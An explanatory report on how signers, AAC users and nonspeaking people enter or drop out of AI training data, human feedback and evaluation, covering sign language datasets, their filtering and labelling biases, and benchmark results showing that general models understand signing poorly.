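# Signers, AAC users and nonspeaking people in AI training data and human feedback

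## Who are signers, AAC users and nonspeaking people, and where could they enter the making of an AI model?

Developers train AI models such as ChatGPT and Gemini on large amounts of text, images, audio and video. They then have people write and rate answers, and have other people try to provoke bad ones. Writing and speech dominate at each step. Signers, users of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) and nonspeaking people communicate wholly or partly in other ways, and much of what they express may never reach a model.

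A signer is a deaf or hearing person who uses a signed language, a natural language produced with the hands, face and body. AAC is anything that supplements or replaces speech, from an alphabet card to a tablet that reads typed words aloud. Nonspeaking people have little or no functional speech. The older label "nonverbal" fits many of them poorly, because they use words by typing, pointing or signing.

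These groups overlap, and the boundaries between them are unclear. RERC on AAC's *Priorities for Future AAC Research and Development* (2024), a white paper from a US research centre, counts signs and gestures as AAC. By that definition, a hearing child with Down syndrome who uses a few dozen signs to support speech is an AAC user, though not a fluent signer. A Deaf adult who never uses her voice does not speak, but few people would call her "nonspeaking". Some deaf people also have cerebral palsy, which can limit signing as well as speech.

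Many writers use "Deaf" for the community that shares a signed language and a culture, and "deaf" for not hearing. *Nothing about us without us* (Atwell, Bragg and colleagues, 2025), an international survey on sign language technology, follows this convention. Many deaf people do not sign or do not see themselves as part of the Deaf community.

### Signed languages

American Sign Language (ASL) has its own grammar and vocabulary, independent of English. It is also a different language from British Sign Language (BSL), although English is the main spoken language in both the United States and Britain. *A Scoping Review of Literacy Interventions Using Signed Languages* gives estimates of 150 to 300 signed languages, depending on how they are classified and documented. Signed languages also vary internally. Many Black signers in the United States use a distinct dialect, Black ASL, and some deafblind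 people use a form of ASL that works through touch.

In 1880 an international congress of deaf educators banned the teaching of signed languages in favour of speech therapy, and attitudes began to change only after William Stokoe's analysis of ASL in 1960 (Yin, Moryossef and colleagues, *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing*, 2021). Atwell and colleagues report that 78 of 193 countries now legally recognise signed languages.

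A sign combines a handshape, a place on or near the body, a movement and an orientation of the hand. Signers also use the face, head and torso at the same time, and linguists call the grammatical movements of these parts non-manual markers. In ASL, the only difference between "You are ready" and "Are you ready?" is that the signer raises their eyebrows for the question, as Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*. In many signed languages, a headshake can negate a sentence that contains no sign for "not", and a signer can express "slowly" by slowing the verb. Yin and colleagues give the example of a signer who expresses "that cup" by signing "cup" with one hand while pointing at the cup with the other. An ASL sign takes about twice as long to produce as an English word, but expressing several things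 at once helps ASL transmit information at a similar rate to English.

The space around the signer is also part of the grammar. A signer can assign an absent person to a spot in the air and later point there to refer to them, and some verbs move from the subject's spot to the object's. To retell a conversation between a tall person and a short one, the signer may shift to one side and look up for the short person's lines, then shift to the other and look down for the tall person's. To describe a car crash, the signer can use a handshape that stands for vehicles and make it swerve and hit something. No dictionary can list such forms in advance, and they are common. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that established vocabulary signs may make up less than 60 per cent of signed discourse.

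None of these languages has a widely used written form. Sutton developed SignWriting in the 1970s from a dance notation. It represents each sign with small symbols for the hands, face and body. HamNoSys, introduced in 1989, is used mainly for linguistic analysis. *Machine Translation from Signed to Spoken Languages* (2022) reviews these systems and finds no generally accepted standard among them. Some deaf communities do write in SignWriting, so these languages are not entirely unwritten. But HamNoSys and its predecessor, Stokoe's notation, remain research tools and are far from practical adoption by signers, according to *SignaApp a modern alternative to support signwriting notation for sign languages* (2025).

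Researchers often resort to glosses, written labels that give each sign a word from the surrounding spoken language. A bare gloss such as YOU READY could mean "You are ready" or "Are you ready?" because it leaves out the eyebrow movements that distinguish the two. A signer who wants a full record in her own language has to make a video, which normally shows her face. If she writes, she will almost always use another language.

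### Why written English is often a second language

Hearing children mostly learn to read a language they already speak. A deaf child whose first language is ASL learns to read English, with its different grammar, and may never have heard it.

Many deaf children also learn their first language late. The usual estimate is that only 5 to 10 per cent of deaf babies have deaf signing parents, and *On the Reliability of the Notion of Native Signer and Its Risks* cites researchers who think this is too high for Australia and parts of Europe. The rest depend on hearing families and schools for early access to a signed language. Yin and colleagues point to studies in which deaf children raised only with spoken language lacked adequate access to a first language during the years when children normally acquire one. Researchers call this language deprivation, and it can have lasting effects on thinking,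 schooling and emotional life.

Deaf people vary widely in their command of written English, from those who write it for a living to those who find a consent form hard to read. Most deaf people who sign are bilingual, but many specialists do not know this. In *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, 60 per cent of the machine-learning practitioners who took part answered a question about it incorrectly, and nearly half of those had worked on sign language processing.

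### How many signers there are

Nobody knows precisely how many people sign. The usual world figure, 70 million, comes from the World Federation of the Deaf. Yin and colleagues use it for deaf people, while Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (2026) uses it for deaf and hard of hearing people who sign. Those are different populations, and the second must be smaller.

Estimates of the number of signers in the UK vary widely depending on who is counted. *Prevalence of British Sign Language*, a page from the hearing-loss charity RNID, gives a figure of about 25,000 people whose main language is a signed one. The British Deaf Association estimates that there are 151,000 BSL users, of whom 87,000 are deaf and 64,000 are hearing. In Scotland's 2022 census, 117,300 people reported some ability in BSL. Applying the same rate to the whole UK gives almost 1.5 million people,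 about sixty times the RNID figure, but this assumes that the rest of the UK resembles Scotland, and the census question did not require fluency.

The United States has worse data on how many people sign. Berger, Otero Class and O'Brien note in *Crosslinguistic Analysis of an English Proficiency Question* (2025) that the last widely cited national estimate of ASL users, 500,000, dates from 1974. The census doesn't count ASL users separately because the Census Bureau codes ASL in the home as English, according to Deaf Equality's *Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2026).

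Signers can interpret a question about how well they speak English in different ways. Berger and colleagues put this question to 19 people whose primary language was ASL. Eight answered "very well", two "well", five "not well" and four "not at all". Some took "speak" to include reading and writing, while others thought it referred only to using their voice. Fourteen of the 19 held advanced degrees, so poor schooling is unlikely to explain the range of answers.

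### AAC, speech and language

AAC systems differ in the units they offer and in how a person selects them. A literate user can say anything by typing letter by letter on a keyboard or alphabet board, but this is usually far slower than speech. Word prediction saves some time. On a symbol grid, each picture stands for a word or phrase, and the user selects several in turn to build a message, which a device may then speak. Symbol grids require little or no reading, but the user can use only the words and phrases that somebody has put on the grid.

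Some AAC users select letters or symbols with their eyes. A camera tracks their gaze, and they choose a cell by looking at it for a moment. People who can move little else can use this method, though it is tiring and needs calibration. Partner-assisted boards need no electronics. The partner points to or reads out rows of letters or pictures until the user signals "yes" with a blink, a sound or a movement, then goes through that row the same way. No record of the message remains unless the partner writes it down.

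Which of these a person can use depends on their literacy. RERC on AAC reports that up to 90 per cent of people with developmental disabilities who need or use AAC reach adulthood without functional literacy, and links this to limited or no teaching. It also reports that only a tenth of the adults with disabilities who need AAC have access to it.

People can lose speech, or never have it, without lacking language. Motor neurone disease can take away a lawyer's speech but leave her command of English largely intact. A stroke may damage language itself, so that a person struggles to find or understand words whether speaking, typing or pointing. Someone who has never spoken may understand a great deal, and outsiders easily underestimate how much because most tests of understanding require some reliable response.

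Other people, including many with profound and multiple learning disabilities, use few or no words or symbols in any medium. They communicate by gesture, vocalisation and behaviour, such as humming when content, turning their head to refuse food or pushing at a door. Some of these signals are deliberate, while others are reactions that a parent or carer has learned to give meaning to. In both cases, someone who knows the person well does much of the interpreting, and a stranger may not realise that the signals mean anything.

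Estimates of the AAC population depend on definitions that vary at least as much as those for signing. RERC on AAC estimates that more than 97 million people worldwide, including 5 million in the United States, cannot rely on speech alone. Tobii Dynavox, which makes communication devices, estimates that around 50 million people need communication aids. *Striving Toward Equity in Health Care for People With Communication Disabilities* cites a national survey in which 10 per cent of American adults living outside institutions reported a speech, language or voice disability, a broader group that includes many people who communicate mainly by speech.

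The most transparent estimate of how many people could benefit from AAC is British. In *Prevalence of people who could benefit from augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)*, Creer, Enderby and Judge (2016) took published figures for each relevant medical condition and asked four to six specialist therapists per client group what share could benefit. The total was 536 people per 100,000, about half a per cent of the population. Dementia contributed most, at 123, followed by Parkinson's disease at 120 and autism at 100, while cerebral palsy contributed only 24. The shares are the therapists' judgement, and most of the people counted may have no AAC.

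None of these figures is for nonspeaking people alone. Creer and colleagues do estimate that about 37 in 100,000 people have profound and multiple learning disabilities, but they extrapolate from 81 people on one London borough's register. RERC on AAC lists a proper count of people who need or use AAC among its research priorities.

### Where people shape a model

People typically influence a model at six stages, though developers vary the details and repeat steps. Each stage accepts some forms of input by default and excludes others. The implications for signers, AAC users and nonspeaking people are mostly inferred from these input formats.

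In **pretraining**, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment in a huge collection called the pretraining corpus, and picks up grammar, facts and attitudes as it does so. *Sign Language Recognition, Generation, and Translation* (2019) describes the usual input for language-processing methods as text from books, newspapers and the web. Many current models also learn from images, audio and video, so the corpus can include signing, though how much depends on what the developer collects. Signers are certainly represented through what they write in English and other written languages.

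AAC users who type are also in the corpus, but a blog post written by eye gaze looks like any other blog post. Conversations over a symbol grid or a partner-assisted board mostly go unrecorded. People who communicate by sound and movement appear in the corpus mainly through what parents, clinicians and strangers write about them.

For **demonstrations**, people write the answers a model should give, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The default input is fluent typed prose. A literate AAC user can write this, but slowly, which matters if the pay or the deadline assumes ordinary typing speed. A Deaf signer can write in English, but a text-only format cannot accept a demonstration signed in ASL. Someone who composes with symbols would need a partner or a program to turn the symbols into sentences.

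**Preference ratings** require less output and more reading. A rater sees two or more answers and marks the best one. Developers use these ratings to train a second system, the reward model, to score answers, then use its scores to train the main model. Many people who use eye gaze or a switch can click to choose an answer, but the answers are often long and in formal English. This shuts out people who do not read and may slow or tire those who read English as a second language.

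Telephone surveys exclude deaf people, and postal surveys often rely on written English, according to *Deaf Sign Language Users, Health Inequities, and Public Health*. Atwell and colleagues specifically wanted to hear from deaf people and contacted more than 120 individuals and organisations, but they still used a written form. They had to simplify its consent text after complaints from the field, and acknowledge that the written format may have affected comprehension. Nine of their 42 respondents were hearing.

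With **AI feedback**, a model does the rating, often by following written rules. People influence the ratings only through those rules and the rating model's earlier training, so a signer or AAC user who helps draft the rules could have wide influence. If nobody from these groups helps, the rating model can rely only on its earlier training, including any gaps in it.

**Red-teaming** means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults. Testers usually type, often over many turns, and adjust each attempt to the last reply, so slow input is a bigger disadvantage here than in rating. A tester who has never used an interpreter or a speech device may not think of the harms that can arise with one, and a hearing tester who does not sign cannot test a signing interface.

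**Use after release** is the last stage, when developers may learn from conversations, complaints and thumbs-up ratings, depending on their terms and the user's settings. People usually type or speak to a model. In August 2026 Google DeepMind let some users sign instead, through a Pixel 11 feature that turns ASL into English text wherever one would type, including in requests to Gemini. The phone records the signer as a set of moving points on the body, a server translates the points, and Gemini receives the English text. In one of Google DeepMind's own test sentences, the translator misread rapid fingerspelling and turned a "bird of prey" into a creature that "eats grey". A general model that receives only the translation cannot check it against the signing. The feature also requires a language to translate from, so it cannot help people whose sounds and movements only their families understand.

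## How much signing is in training data, and why is there so little?

The largest public collection of signing with translations holds about 3,200 hours of video. Google DeepMind trained SL2T, the model behind the Pixel's sign-to-text feature, on more than 100,000 hours but has not released the data. There seems to be no published figure for general models such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

### From 11 hours to 100,000

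Training a translation system requires signing paired with text that means the same thing. For years the standard collection was PHOENIX14T (2018), which has 11 hours of weather forecasts that nine interpreters signed on German television. Other teams filmed signers themselves. For How2Sign, 11 people signed 79 hours of instructional monologues in a studio. Filming signers is slow and expensive, but it can work for a narrow task. *FSboard* (2024) has more than 250 hours of people fingerspelling to smartphones, over ten times as much as any earlier fingerspelling collection.

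Online video made much larger collections possible. *Open-Domain Sign Language Translation Learned from Online Video* (2022) introduced OpenASL, 288 hours of captioned ASL from about 220 signers. Nearly all of these signers came from three YouTube channels, two for news and one run by the National Association of the Deaf. For *YouTube-ASL*, Uthus, Tanzer and Georg (2023) searched all of YouTube and collected 984 hours from 2,519 channels. They use the number of channels as a rough minimum for the number of signers, a cautious method that would give OpenASL only three.

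*YouTube-SL-25* (Tanzer and Zhang, 2024) extended the search to other signed languages and reached 3,207 hours. The collection includes at least 55 languages, but Tanzer and Zhang named it after the 25 or so with at least 15 hours each, to avoid overstating its coverage. Even 15 hours is very little. The figures in this table come mainly from the review by Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues.

| Collection | Year | Signed languages | Hours | Signers | Where the signing comes from |
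|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX14T | 2018 | German | 11 | 9 | Interpreted television |
| BOBSL | 2021 | British | 1,467 | 39 | Interpreted television |
| OpenASL | 2022 | American | 288 | about 220 | Three YouTube channels |
| YouTube-ASL | 2023 | American | 984 | over 2,500 | YouTube |
| YouTube-SL-25 | 2024 | over 25 | 3,207 | over 3,000 | YouTube |
| CSL-News | 2025 | Chinese | 1,985 | not reported | Interpreted television news |
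| SL2T's training data | 2026 | over 50 | over 100,000 | not reported | not reported |

Adding up the rows would count some videos three times, since most of OpenASL is also in YouTube-ASL, and all of YouTube-ASL is in YouTube-SL-25.

SL2T's dataset is about thirty times the size of YouTube-SL-25. Roughly a quarter of it is ASL, or some 25,000 hours, compared with 1,394 in YouTube-SL-25. The rest would average about 1,500 hours for each of the other languages, but the hours may be unevenly spread, as they are in YouTube-SL-25, where ASL takes up 43 per cent of the total and the median language has 13 hours. Google DeepMind mentions collecting data with Deaf partners, but its announcement doesn't give the number of signers, the share of the data that came from the web, or the hours for any language except ASL. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether SL2T's data has the same gaps as the public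 collections.

Speech and text data are still far more plentiful than signing data. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio, almost seven times what SL2T had four years later. Comparing hours is fair because ASL and spoken English convey information at similar rates. The captions in YouTube-SL-25 come to 104 million characters, about as much text as 200 novels, while Meta trained its Llama 3 language models in 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Datasets for translation between spoken languages are also much larger. According to Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, they often contain tens or hundreds of millions of sentence pairs, while YouTube-SL-25 has 2.16 million captions.

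*Scaling Sign Language Translation* (2024) reports that extra training data improved translation by varying amounts, even when the extra data was ordinary text in two spoken languages. Tanzer and Zhang found that training on many signed languages together improved results both for the languages with more data and for those with less, among the ones they tested. Training on ASL can therefore help a model translate a signed language with 20 hours of video, but the model still needs data in that language to learn its vocabulary.

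The public collections can also shrink. YouTube-ASL and YouTube-SL-25 are lists of video addresses, so anyone who wants the signing must download it from YouTube, and a video disappears from the collection when its owner deletes it. *SignRAG* (2026), which describes a translation system, could obtain only 434,953 of 530,161 YouTube-ASL samples, or 82 per cent.

### How signing drops out of general training data

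Text corpora contain no signing except the little that people write in SignWriting. They also contain glosses, English translations of what signers said, and descriptions of how to form signs. A language model can therefore be trained on a lot of text about ASL grammar without any ASL sentences in its training data.

A video corpus could include the signing itself, but what a model can learn from it depends on how the developer pairs video with text. Developers often match each clip with a transcript of its speech. If a Deaf woman signs in silence, a pipeline that requires a transcript will discard her video. If a politician speaks while an interpreter signs in the corner, the pipeline keeps the clip but matches it with the politician's words, which the interpreter signs a few seconds later. Some developers have a model write descriptions of the clips instead. A model that doesn't understand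 ASL can describe a woman moving her hands, but not what she is saying.

These losses are inferred from how the pipelines work. No published audit appears to have counted the signing in a general video corpus or checked how much of it survives filtering. The most comprehensive survey of signing data, *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* (Ni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), covers 120 datasets in 35 signed languages, but all of them were built specifically for signing.

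Auditing a training corpus for signing looks feasible. *Seeing, Signing, and Saying* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses vision-language models, which take both images and text, to help collect signing videos from social media. A developer could run a similar detector on a random sample of its corpus and have signers check the results. Outsiders can't do this without access to the corpus.

Requiring videos to have speech would probably exclude some of the best material. Tanzer and Zhang found that when a signing video on YouTube had no speech track, its captions were almost always well aligned with the signing. These videos typically came from channels where Deaf people produced the content.

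### How it drops out even when researchers look for it

Uthus and colleagues at Google started by collecting every video that YouTube's software had tagged as related to sign language. The software used titles, descriptions and other signals, but it couldn't recognise signing. The search would therefore probably miss a video of a Deaf cook signing a recipe if it was titled "Easy lasagne", though it might include one of a hearing lecturer talking about sign language.

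The team then kept only videos with manually uploaded captions, because automatic captions follow the speech. They also dropped very short, very long and low-quality videos. Because they wanted monologues, they used person-detection software to keep only videos that showed exactly one person on screen during at least one caption. This excluded much of the conversation between signers, even though conversation is how most people mostly use a language.

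That left 88,002 candidates. Three native ASL signers reviewed them over several months and accepted 11,093, about one in eight. They rejected videos in other signed languages and videos whose captions mistranslated the signing or were out of sync with it. Some of the rejected videos contained no signing, so the rejected share does not measure how much ASL was lost.

Hiring native signers for dozens of languages would have been far harder, so Tanzer and Zhang didn't try. Tanzer, a hearing signer who knows several signed languages but none natively, reviewed the candidates over a four-day weekend. He sampled a few videos from each channel, starting with the channels that had the most hours. After the first 1,000 of about 18,000 channels, he reviewed only selected smaller ones. A later check of 100 random videos found one that clearly did not belong and four more that were doubtful. His method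 therefore let in few bad videos, but it missed small channels. YouTube-SL-25 has over three times as many hours as YouTube-ASL but only about a fifth more channels.

The acceptance rate also varied sharply by region. Most candidate videos from Central and South America were live events with a small interpreter on screen and badly timed captions, and Tanzer rejected them. He and Zhang expect carefully produced video to be more common in rich countries. If they are right, any filter for quality will also favour those countries. They argue that future collections will have to use lower-quality video.

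### What captions and glosses leave out

Signing that passes every filter may still have a text label that matches it poorly. On television, for example, a subtitler shortens the speech to fit the screen and the viewer's reading speed, while an interpreter translates the same speech into BSL, with a delay. A model trained on BOBSL, which comes from BBC programmes, has to learn from pairs of subtitles and signing in which neither is a translation of the other. *SignGPT and the Visual Language Toolkit* (Brown, Ranum and colleagues, 2026), a paper by British linguists and engineers who are building a BSL translation system, gives this mismatch as one reason to prefer data that linguists have annotated by hand.

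Very little signing video is annotated. The BSL Corpus contains 125 hours of video of 249 signers, and Brown and colleagues report that linguists have annotated only about 15 per cent of it. Annotators have to mark where each sign begins and ends, which is difficult because signs run into each other and no single cue shows the boundary. The SignGPT team is developing software that proposes boundaries and labels for a person to correct, and hopes to increase the amount of annotated BSL tenfold. On some datasets, such software already predicts human-marked boundaries with up to 85 per cent accuracy.

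Much research relies on glosses, which have their own problems. *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024) examines how widespread these problems are. Its five authors are all deaf or hard of hearing. They searched computer science preprints from January 2021 to November 2023 for "sign language", found 222 papers, and narrowed them to 101 about models that take signing as input. Two annotators coded each paper for its motivation, datasets, labels and methods, and a third settled disagreements.

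Half of the papers, 51, used glosses as the model's output or as an intermediate step. Almost none explained how the glosses were designed, though designs vary between projects. WLASL, a popular collection of single ASL signs scraped from the web, uses the label PRESENT for both the sign for a gift and the sign for the current time. It also has separate labels, DORM and DORMITORY, for the same ASL sign. A model that learns these labels perfectly will also learn these mistakes about ASL, which come from English spelling.

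Another 18 papers describe models trained directly on translations into a spoken language, without glosses. This avoids arbitrary labels but brings back the problem of loose subtitles. Desai and colleagues give the example of a signed music video captioned with the song's lyrics, which are accurate but don't show how the performer signed them.

Researchers also often reduce the video of a signer to a set of moving points. *SignVerse-2M* (2026) does this for two million clips of public video in more than 55 signed languages, to give other teams one consistent format. The points are compact and reveal less about the person than video would. But the software that finds them was trained mostly on everyday actions and gestures, where precise handshapes matter less than in signing. Of the 101 papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed, 34 used such points. They also cite work that recommends a smaller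 set of points without facial expression, which would remove much of the grammar.

### Interpreters, and what counts as fluent

PHOENIX14T has nine signers, and BOBSL has 39, who each signed for almost 38 hours on average. A model trained on so few people can learn their personal habits as if they were part of the language.

Most of the people in these broadcasts are interpreters, and most interpreters are hearing. Desai and colleagues identified 43 public datasets in the papers they reviewed. Sixteen contained only deaf or hard of hearing contributors, 11 contained a mixture, and three contained only interpreters. Another 12 had no information about who the contributors were, and the paper doesn't account for the remaining one. Interpreter-only datasets were a small share of the total, but all three were long-standing benchmarks, and 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing used them.

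Interpreting live television is hard, and this affects the signing. Drawing on studies of interpreting in general, Brown and colleagues say interpreters are likely to leave things out, substitute one thing for another, spell out what the speaker only implied and use stock phrases. Hearing interpreters may also stay closer to the structure of the spoken original than deaf interpreters do. Desai and colleagues cite research in which Deaf viewers had trouble understanding interpreters in some of the same broadcasts that researchers use to train models. They worry that Deaf people will end up adjusting their signing to suit the software.

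Interpreted television also has advantages. It offers many hours of clear video, and the BBC covers a broader and more even range of subjects than YouTube does. Uthus and colleagues consider BOBSL and their own collection complementary, although the two are in different languages. But if the test data is also interpreted signing, a model can score well without being tested on how Deaf people sign to each other.

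Collections that replace interpreters with "fluent" deaf signers have to decide who counts as fluent. Sem-Lex, a collection of single ASL signs, defined fluent signers as people who had acquired a signed language in childhood. That excludes the many deaf people who first learned to sign as teenagers or adults, who will want to use the technology too. YouTube-ASL accepted every level of skill, provided that an ASL user could understand the signing and the captions were correct. That seems better for a model that has to understand signers. Learners' mistakes would be a bigger problem for a model that produces signing, as both YouTube papers acknowledge.

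Desai and colleagues attribute these patterns mainly to hearing people who do not sign, who make most of the field's decisions and choose what is convenient. Their counts establish the patterns, but they did not compare papers by deaf and hearing authors, so the explanation is their judgement, informed by their experience in the field. Their review also ends in 2023, before most of the growth in data from the web, so it does not show whether interpreter-only benchmarks still dominate.

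### Which countries and dialects

Public data on signing comes mostly from Europe, North America and East Asia, according to a survey by Ni and colleagues. American, British, Chinese and German signed languages have the most data, while there is little or none from Africa, South Asia, or Indigenous and village communities. The survey covers 35 languages, at most a quarter of those in use, although YouTube-SL-25 alone contains at least a little signing in 55.

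For some sign languages, the main source is religious. JWSign, a collection of Bible translations, has 184 hours of Mexican Sign Language and 81 hours of Peruvian Sign Language, compared with four and two hours in YouTube-SL-25. A model would get plenty of grammar from Bible translations but learn little about how to discuss a prescription or a tenancy agreement. Thin coverage can also depend on a single source. All 25 hours of Pakistani signing in YouTube-SL-25 come from one channel.

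The information needed to check for bias within a language is mostly missing. Ni and colleagues tried to assess how diverse the signers in each dataset were and how closely the recordings resembled everyday signing, but the documentation rarely included this information. Few datasets record regional variation or even which hand a signer favours, although about one person in ten is left-handed, and left-handed signers mirror the signs. Google DeepMind says it worked on fairness for left-handed signers in SL2T. Ni and colleagues propose a standard 24-field form for describing datasets, but Deaf communities have not yet reviewed it. Ni and colleagues copied their figures from the original papers, so any errors in those papers' figures will have carried over.

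Black ASL is a particular concern because a dataset can include Black signers and still lose their dialect. The makers of Sem-Lex deliberately recruited signers of different races, but they discarded any sign that was not on a fixed list, and Desai and colleagues point out that ASL dictionaries have historically favoured the signing of white people. In ASL Citizen, another collection of single signs, contributors copied a model signer, so they could not use their own signs. Both rules are meant to ensure that every video under a label shows the same sign. Desai and colleagues, two of whom had worked on ASL Citizen, don't report how many signs Sem-Lex discarded or how many of those were Black ASL, so the size of the loss is unknown.

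People on YouTube choose their own signs, so web video may contain more Black ASL than recordings in which signers are told which sign to use. The published statistics for YouTube-ASL and YouTube-SL-25 do not include the amount, and neither does Google DeepMind's announcement of SL2T. The nearest available figure is for skin tone and comes from Tanzer and Zhang, who ran a classifier over YouTube-SL-25 and found that people with skin in the darker half of a ten-point scale accounted for 1.9 per cent of the video, or 60 hours. Because that figure covers the whole collection, including Polish and Japanese signing, it does not give the share of Black signers in the ASL videos, and not every Black signer uses Black ASL.

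Some researchers try to make up for narrow data by generating variety. *SignNet-1M* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes existing videos in American, Chinese and German signed languages and changes the camera angle, the background and the signer's appearance, while keeping the movements the same. This may well help a model cope with unfamiliar faces and rooms. But if the software replaces a white signer with a Black one, the new figure still signs exactly as the white signer did.

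## How well do AI models understand signing?

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini can recognise some single signs, but in published tests they can barely follow signed sentences. Systems trained specifically to translate signing do much better. The best known, Google DeepMind's SL2T, has scored higher than a Deaf signer on an ASL translation benchmark, though the signer translated only 40 sentences and the score doesn't measure understanding alone.

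### Single signs

*CNSL-bench* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 6,707 signs from China's official sign dictionary. Each sign appears in three forms: a written description of the movements, an illustration, and a video of someone signing it. In each of the resulting 20,121 questions, the model gets one form and picks the sign's meaning from four options. GPT-5 did best on all three forms.

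| What the model gets | GPT-5 | People | Guessing | GPT-5 after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 89.6% | 96.9% | 25.2% | 0.90 |
| Illustration | 67.0% | 97.4% | 24.7% | 0.58 |
| Video | 56.7% | 97.4% | 25.0% | 0.44 |

The last column shows how far GPT-5 got from guessing (0) to human performance (1). For video, that is (56.72 − 25.04) / (97.39 − 25.04), or about 0.44. The human scores come from three sign language students, one of them hearing-impaired, who answered questions on 1,500 of the signs. A high share of those signs spell letters or trace characters, and on video GPT-5 did worse on such signs than on the full set. The video gap would probably have been a little wider if GPT-5 had been tested on the same sample.

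The written descriptions do not test whether a model can read signs, because a person has already watched the sign and put it into words. The description of "laptop" mentions striking keys, so the model only has to pick which of four things has keys. Given the video of the same sign, Gemini 2.5 Pro described one hand resting on the back of the other and chose "because". A model can learn to solve the written version from text about signing, which is far more common in training data than signing itself.

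Even the video score may overstate how well the models understand signing. The wrong options are the meanings of randomly chosen signs, so a rough impression of the movement is often enough to pick the right answer. Zhao and colleagues also tried wrong options with similar meanings and concluded that they made little difference. But they tested this on only one model, Qwen-VL-Plus, whose video score was already close to chance and could not fall much further. On written descriptions, where it had been doing well, its score fell from 72 to 64 per cent.

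Scores drop sharply when models have no options to choose from. *Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Javorek, Honzík and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 668 clips covering 300 ASL signs, asking them to name each sign. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 24 per cent right and GPT-5 got 16 per cent, while no open-weight model reached 2 per cent. Accepting synonyms raised each of the two leading models' scores by less than two percentage points. A specialist system has reached 90 per cent on the same signs, but it only has to choose among those 300. Gemini's score rose to 32 per cent when it also received the list of 300. The clips come from WLASL, which labels DORM and DORMITORY as separate signs, so some answers marked wrong may reflect faults in the labels.

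Javorek and colleagues also asked Gemini whether a clip showed a particular sign. It said yes for 94 per cent of clips that did, but also for 47 per cent of those that did not. Adding a written description of the sign cut the false yeses to 8 per cent, but also cut the correct ones to 68 per cent. So someone who signs "water" to a model and asks whether that was the sign for water learns very little from a yes. Tanzer (2024), in *FLEURS-ASL*, describes seeing several users conclude from tests like this that a model understood signing, when the context had given the answer away or the translation was completely wrong.

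Keleş, Özyürek and colleagues (2025), in *The Visual Iconicity Challenge*, asked models to match 96 signs from Sign Language of the Netherlands to a list of 96 meanings. The newest general-purpose models in these tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, correctly matched 28 and 14 signs respectively. Four hearing students who did not sign each took a quarter of the signs and together matched 40. A deaf signer of Turkish Sign Language who did not know Sign Language of the Netherlands matched 57.

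These people were guessing from resemblance, which is often possible because two thirds of the signs in the set look something like what they mean. Anyone who knew the language would have matched nearly all of them. The models therefore showed little knowledge of the language, and they were also worse at guessing than people who didn't know it. They did best on obvious signs such as TELEPHONE and PISTOL. Part of the problem seems to be perception, since across 17 models, those better at identifying handshape, location and movement were also much better at guessing meanings.

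Most of these tests give the model a few still frames instead of continuous video, which could hide fast movements. But more frames don't reliably help. GPT-5 did better on the Chinese signs with ten frames a second than with two, but its score on the ASL signs fell from 16 to 12 per cent when Javorek and colleagues raised the number of frames from 8 to 64.

OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and newer models may do much better. Progress up to early 2026 was mixed. On the Dutch signs, Google's models improved from 17 matches with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 28 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while OpenAI's went from 15 with GPT-5 to 14 with GPT-5.4.

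### Signed sentences

A clip of a single sign is much easier for a model to understand than signed conversation. It shows one dictionary form with a clear beginning and end, and involves little of the facial grammar and use of space that sentences depend on.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a signer says in Chinese Sign Language that the weather is nice today, neither cold nor hot. Gemini 3 Pro translated this as "forget", and GPT-5.1 as the number one. This single example was chosen to show failure, but larger tests also suggest that AI models understand signing poorly.

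Researchers usually score translations by comparing them automatically with a reference translation. The older measure, BLEU, counts the words and short phrases the two share. BLEURT uses a language model fine-tuned on human judgements of translation quality, so it can give credit to a translation that is worded differently from the reference. *FEA-SLT* (2026), which describes a translation system with a particular focus on facial expressions, reports BLEURT scores multiplied by 100, as is usual. These scores aren't percentages, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half the sentences are right.

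A model can score above zero without understanding signing. Tanzer asked three leading models of 2024 to translate ASL and found no meaningful understanding in any of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored 20.6 and GPT-4o scored 32.2, a difference Tanzer attributes to the length of their answers.

Later models scored low by that standard. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports BLEURT scores of 24.6 for GPT-5 and 30.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on How2Sign, the collection of instructional monologues. Gemini reached 36.5 on OpenASL, so it may recognize an occasional sign.

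Hu and colleagues trained a small general-purpose model, InternVL 2.5 with one billion parameters, on about 1,060 hours of ASL. It scored 50.4 on How2Sign, while the eight-billion-parameter version scored 25.1 without that training. Tanzer reports that a person translating a sample of How2Sign clips scored only about 57, and notes that such short clips are hard to understand without context.

This suggests that general models do badly mainly because they have had too little training on signing, not because they are too small or of the wrong type. But ordinary training was not quite enough. Hu and colleagues noticed that their model could produce fluent translations while giving a lot of weight to the background and the signer's clothes, so they added training signals that directed it to the hands and face, and to the moments when movement peaks.

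Another way to test a translation is to ask whether it preserves the facts. Testa, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *SLU-2K*, had a language model write 2,350 multiple-choice questions about times, places, numbers and other details in German weather forecasts and everyday Chinese sentences. A language model then had to answer each question using only a system's translation of the signing. With translations by Gemini 3 Flash, it got 7 per cent of the German questions and 6 per cent of the Chinese ones right. (Guessing among five options would normally give 20 per cent, but Testa and colleagues had removed questions that language models could answer without the sentence.)

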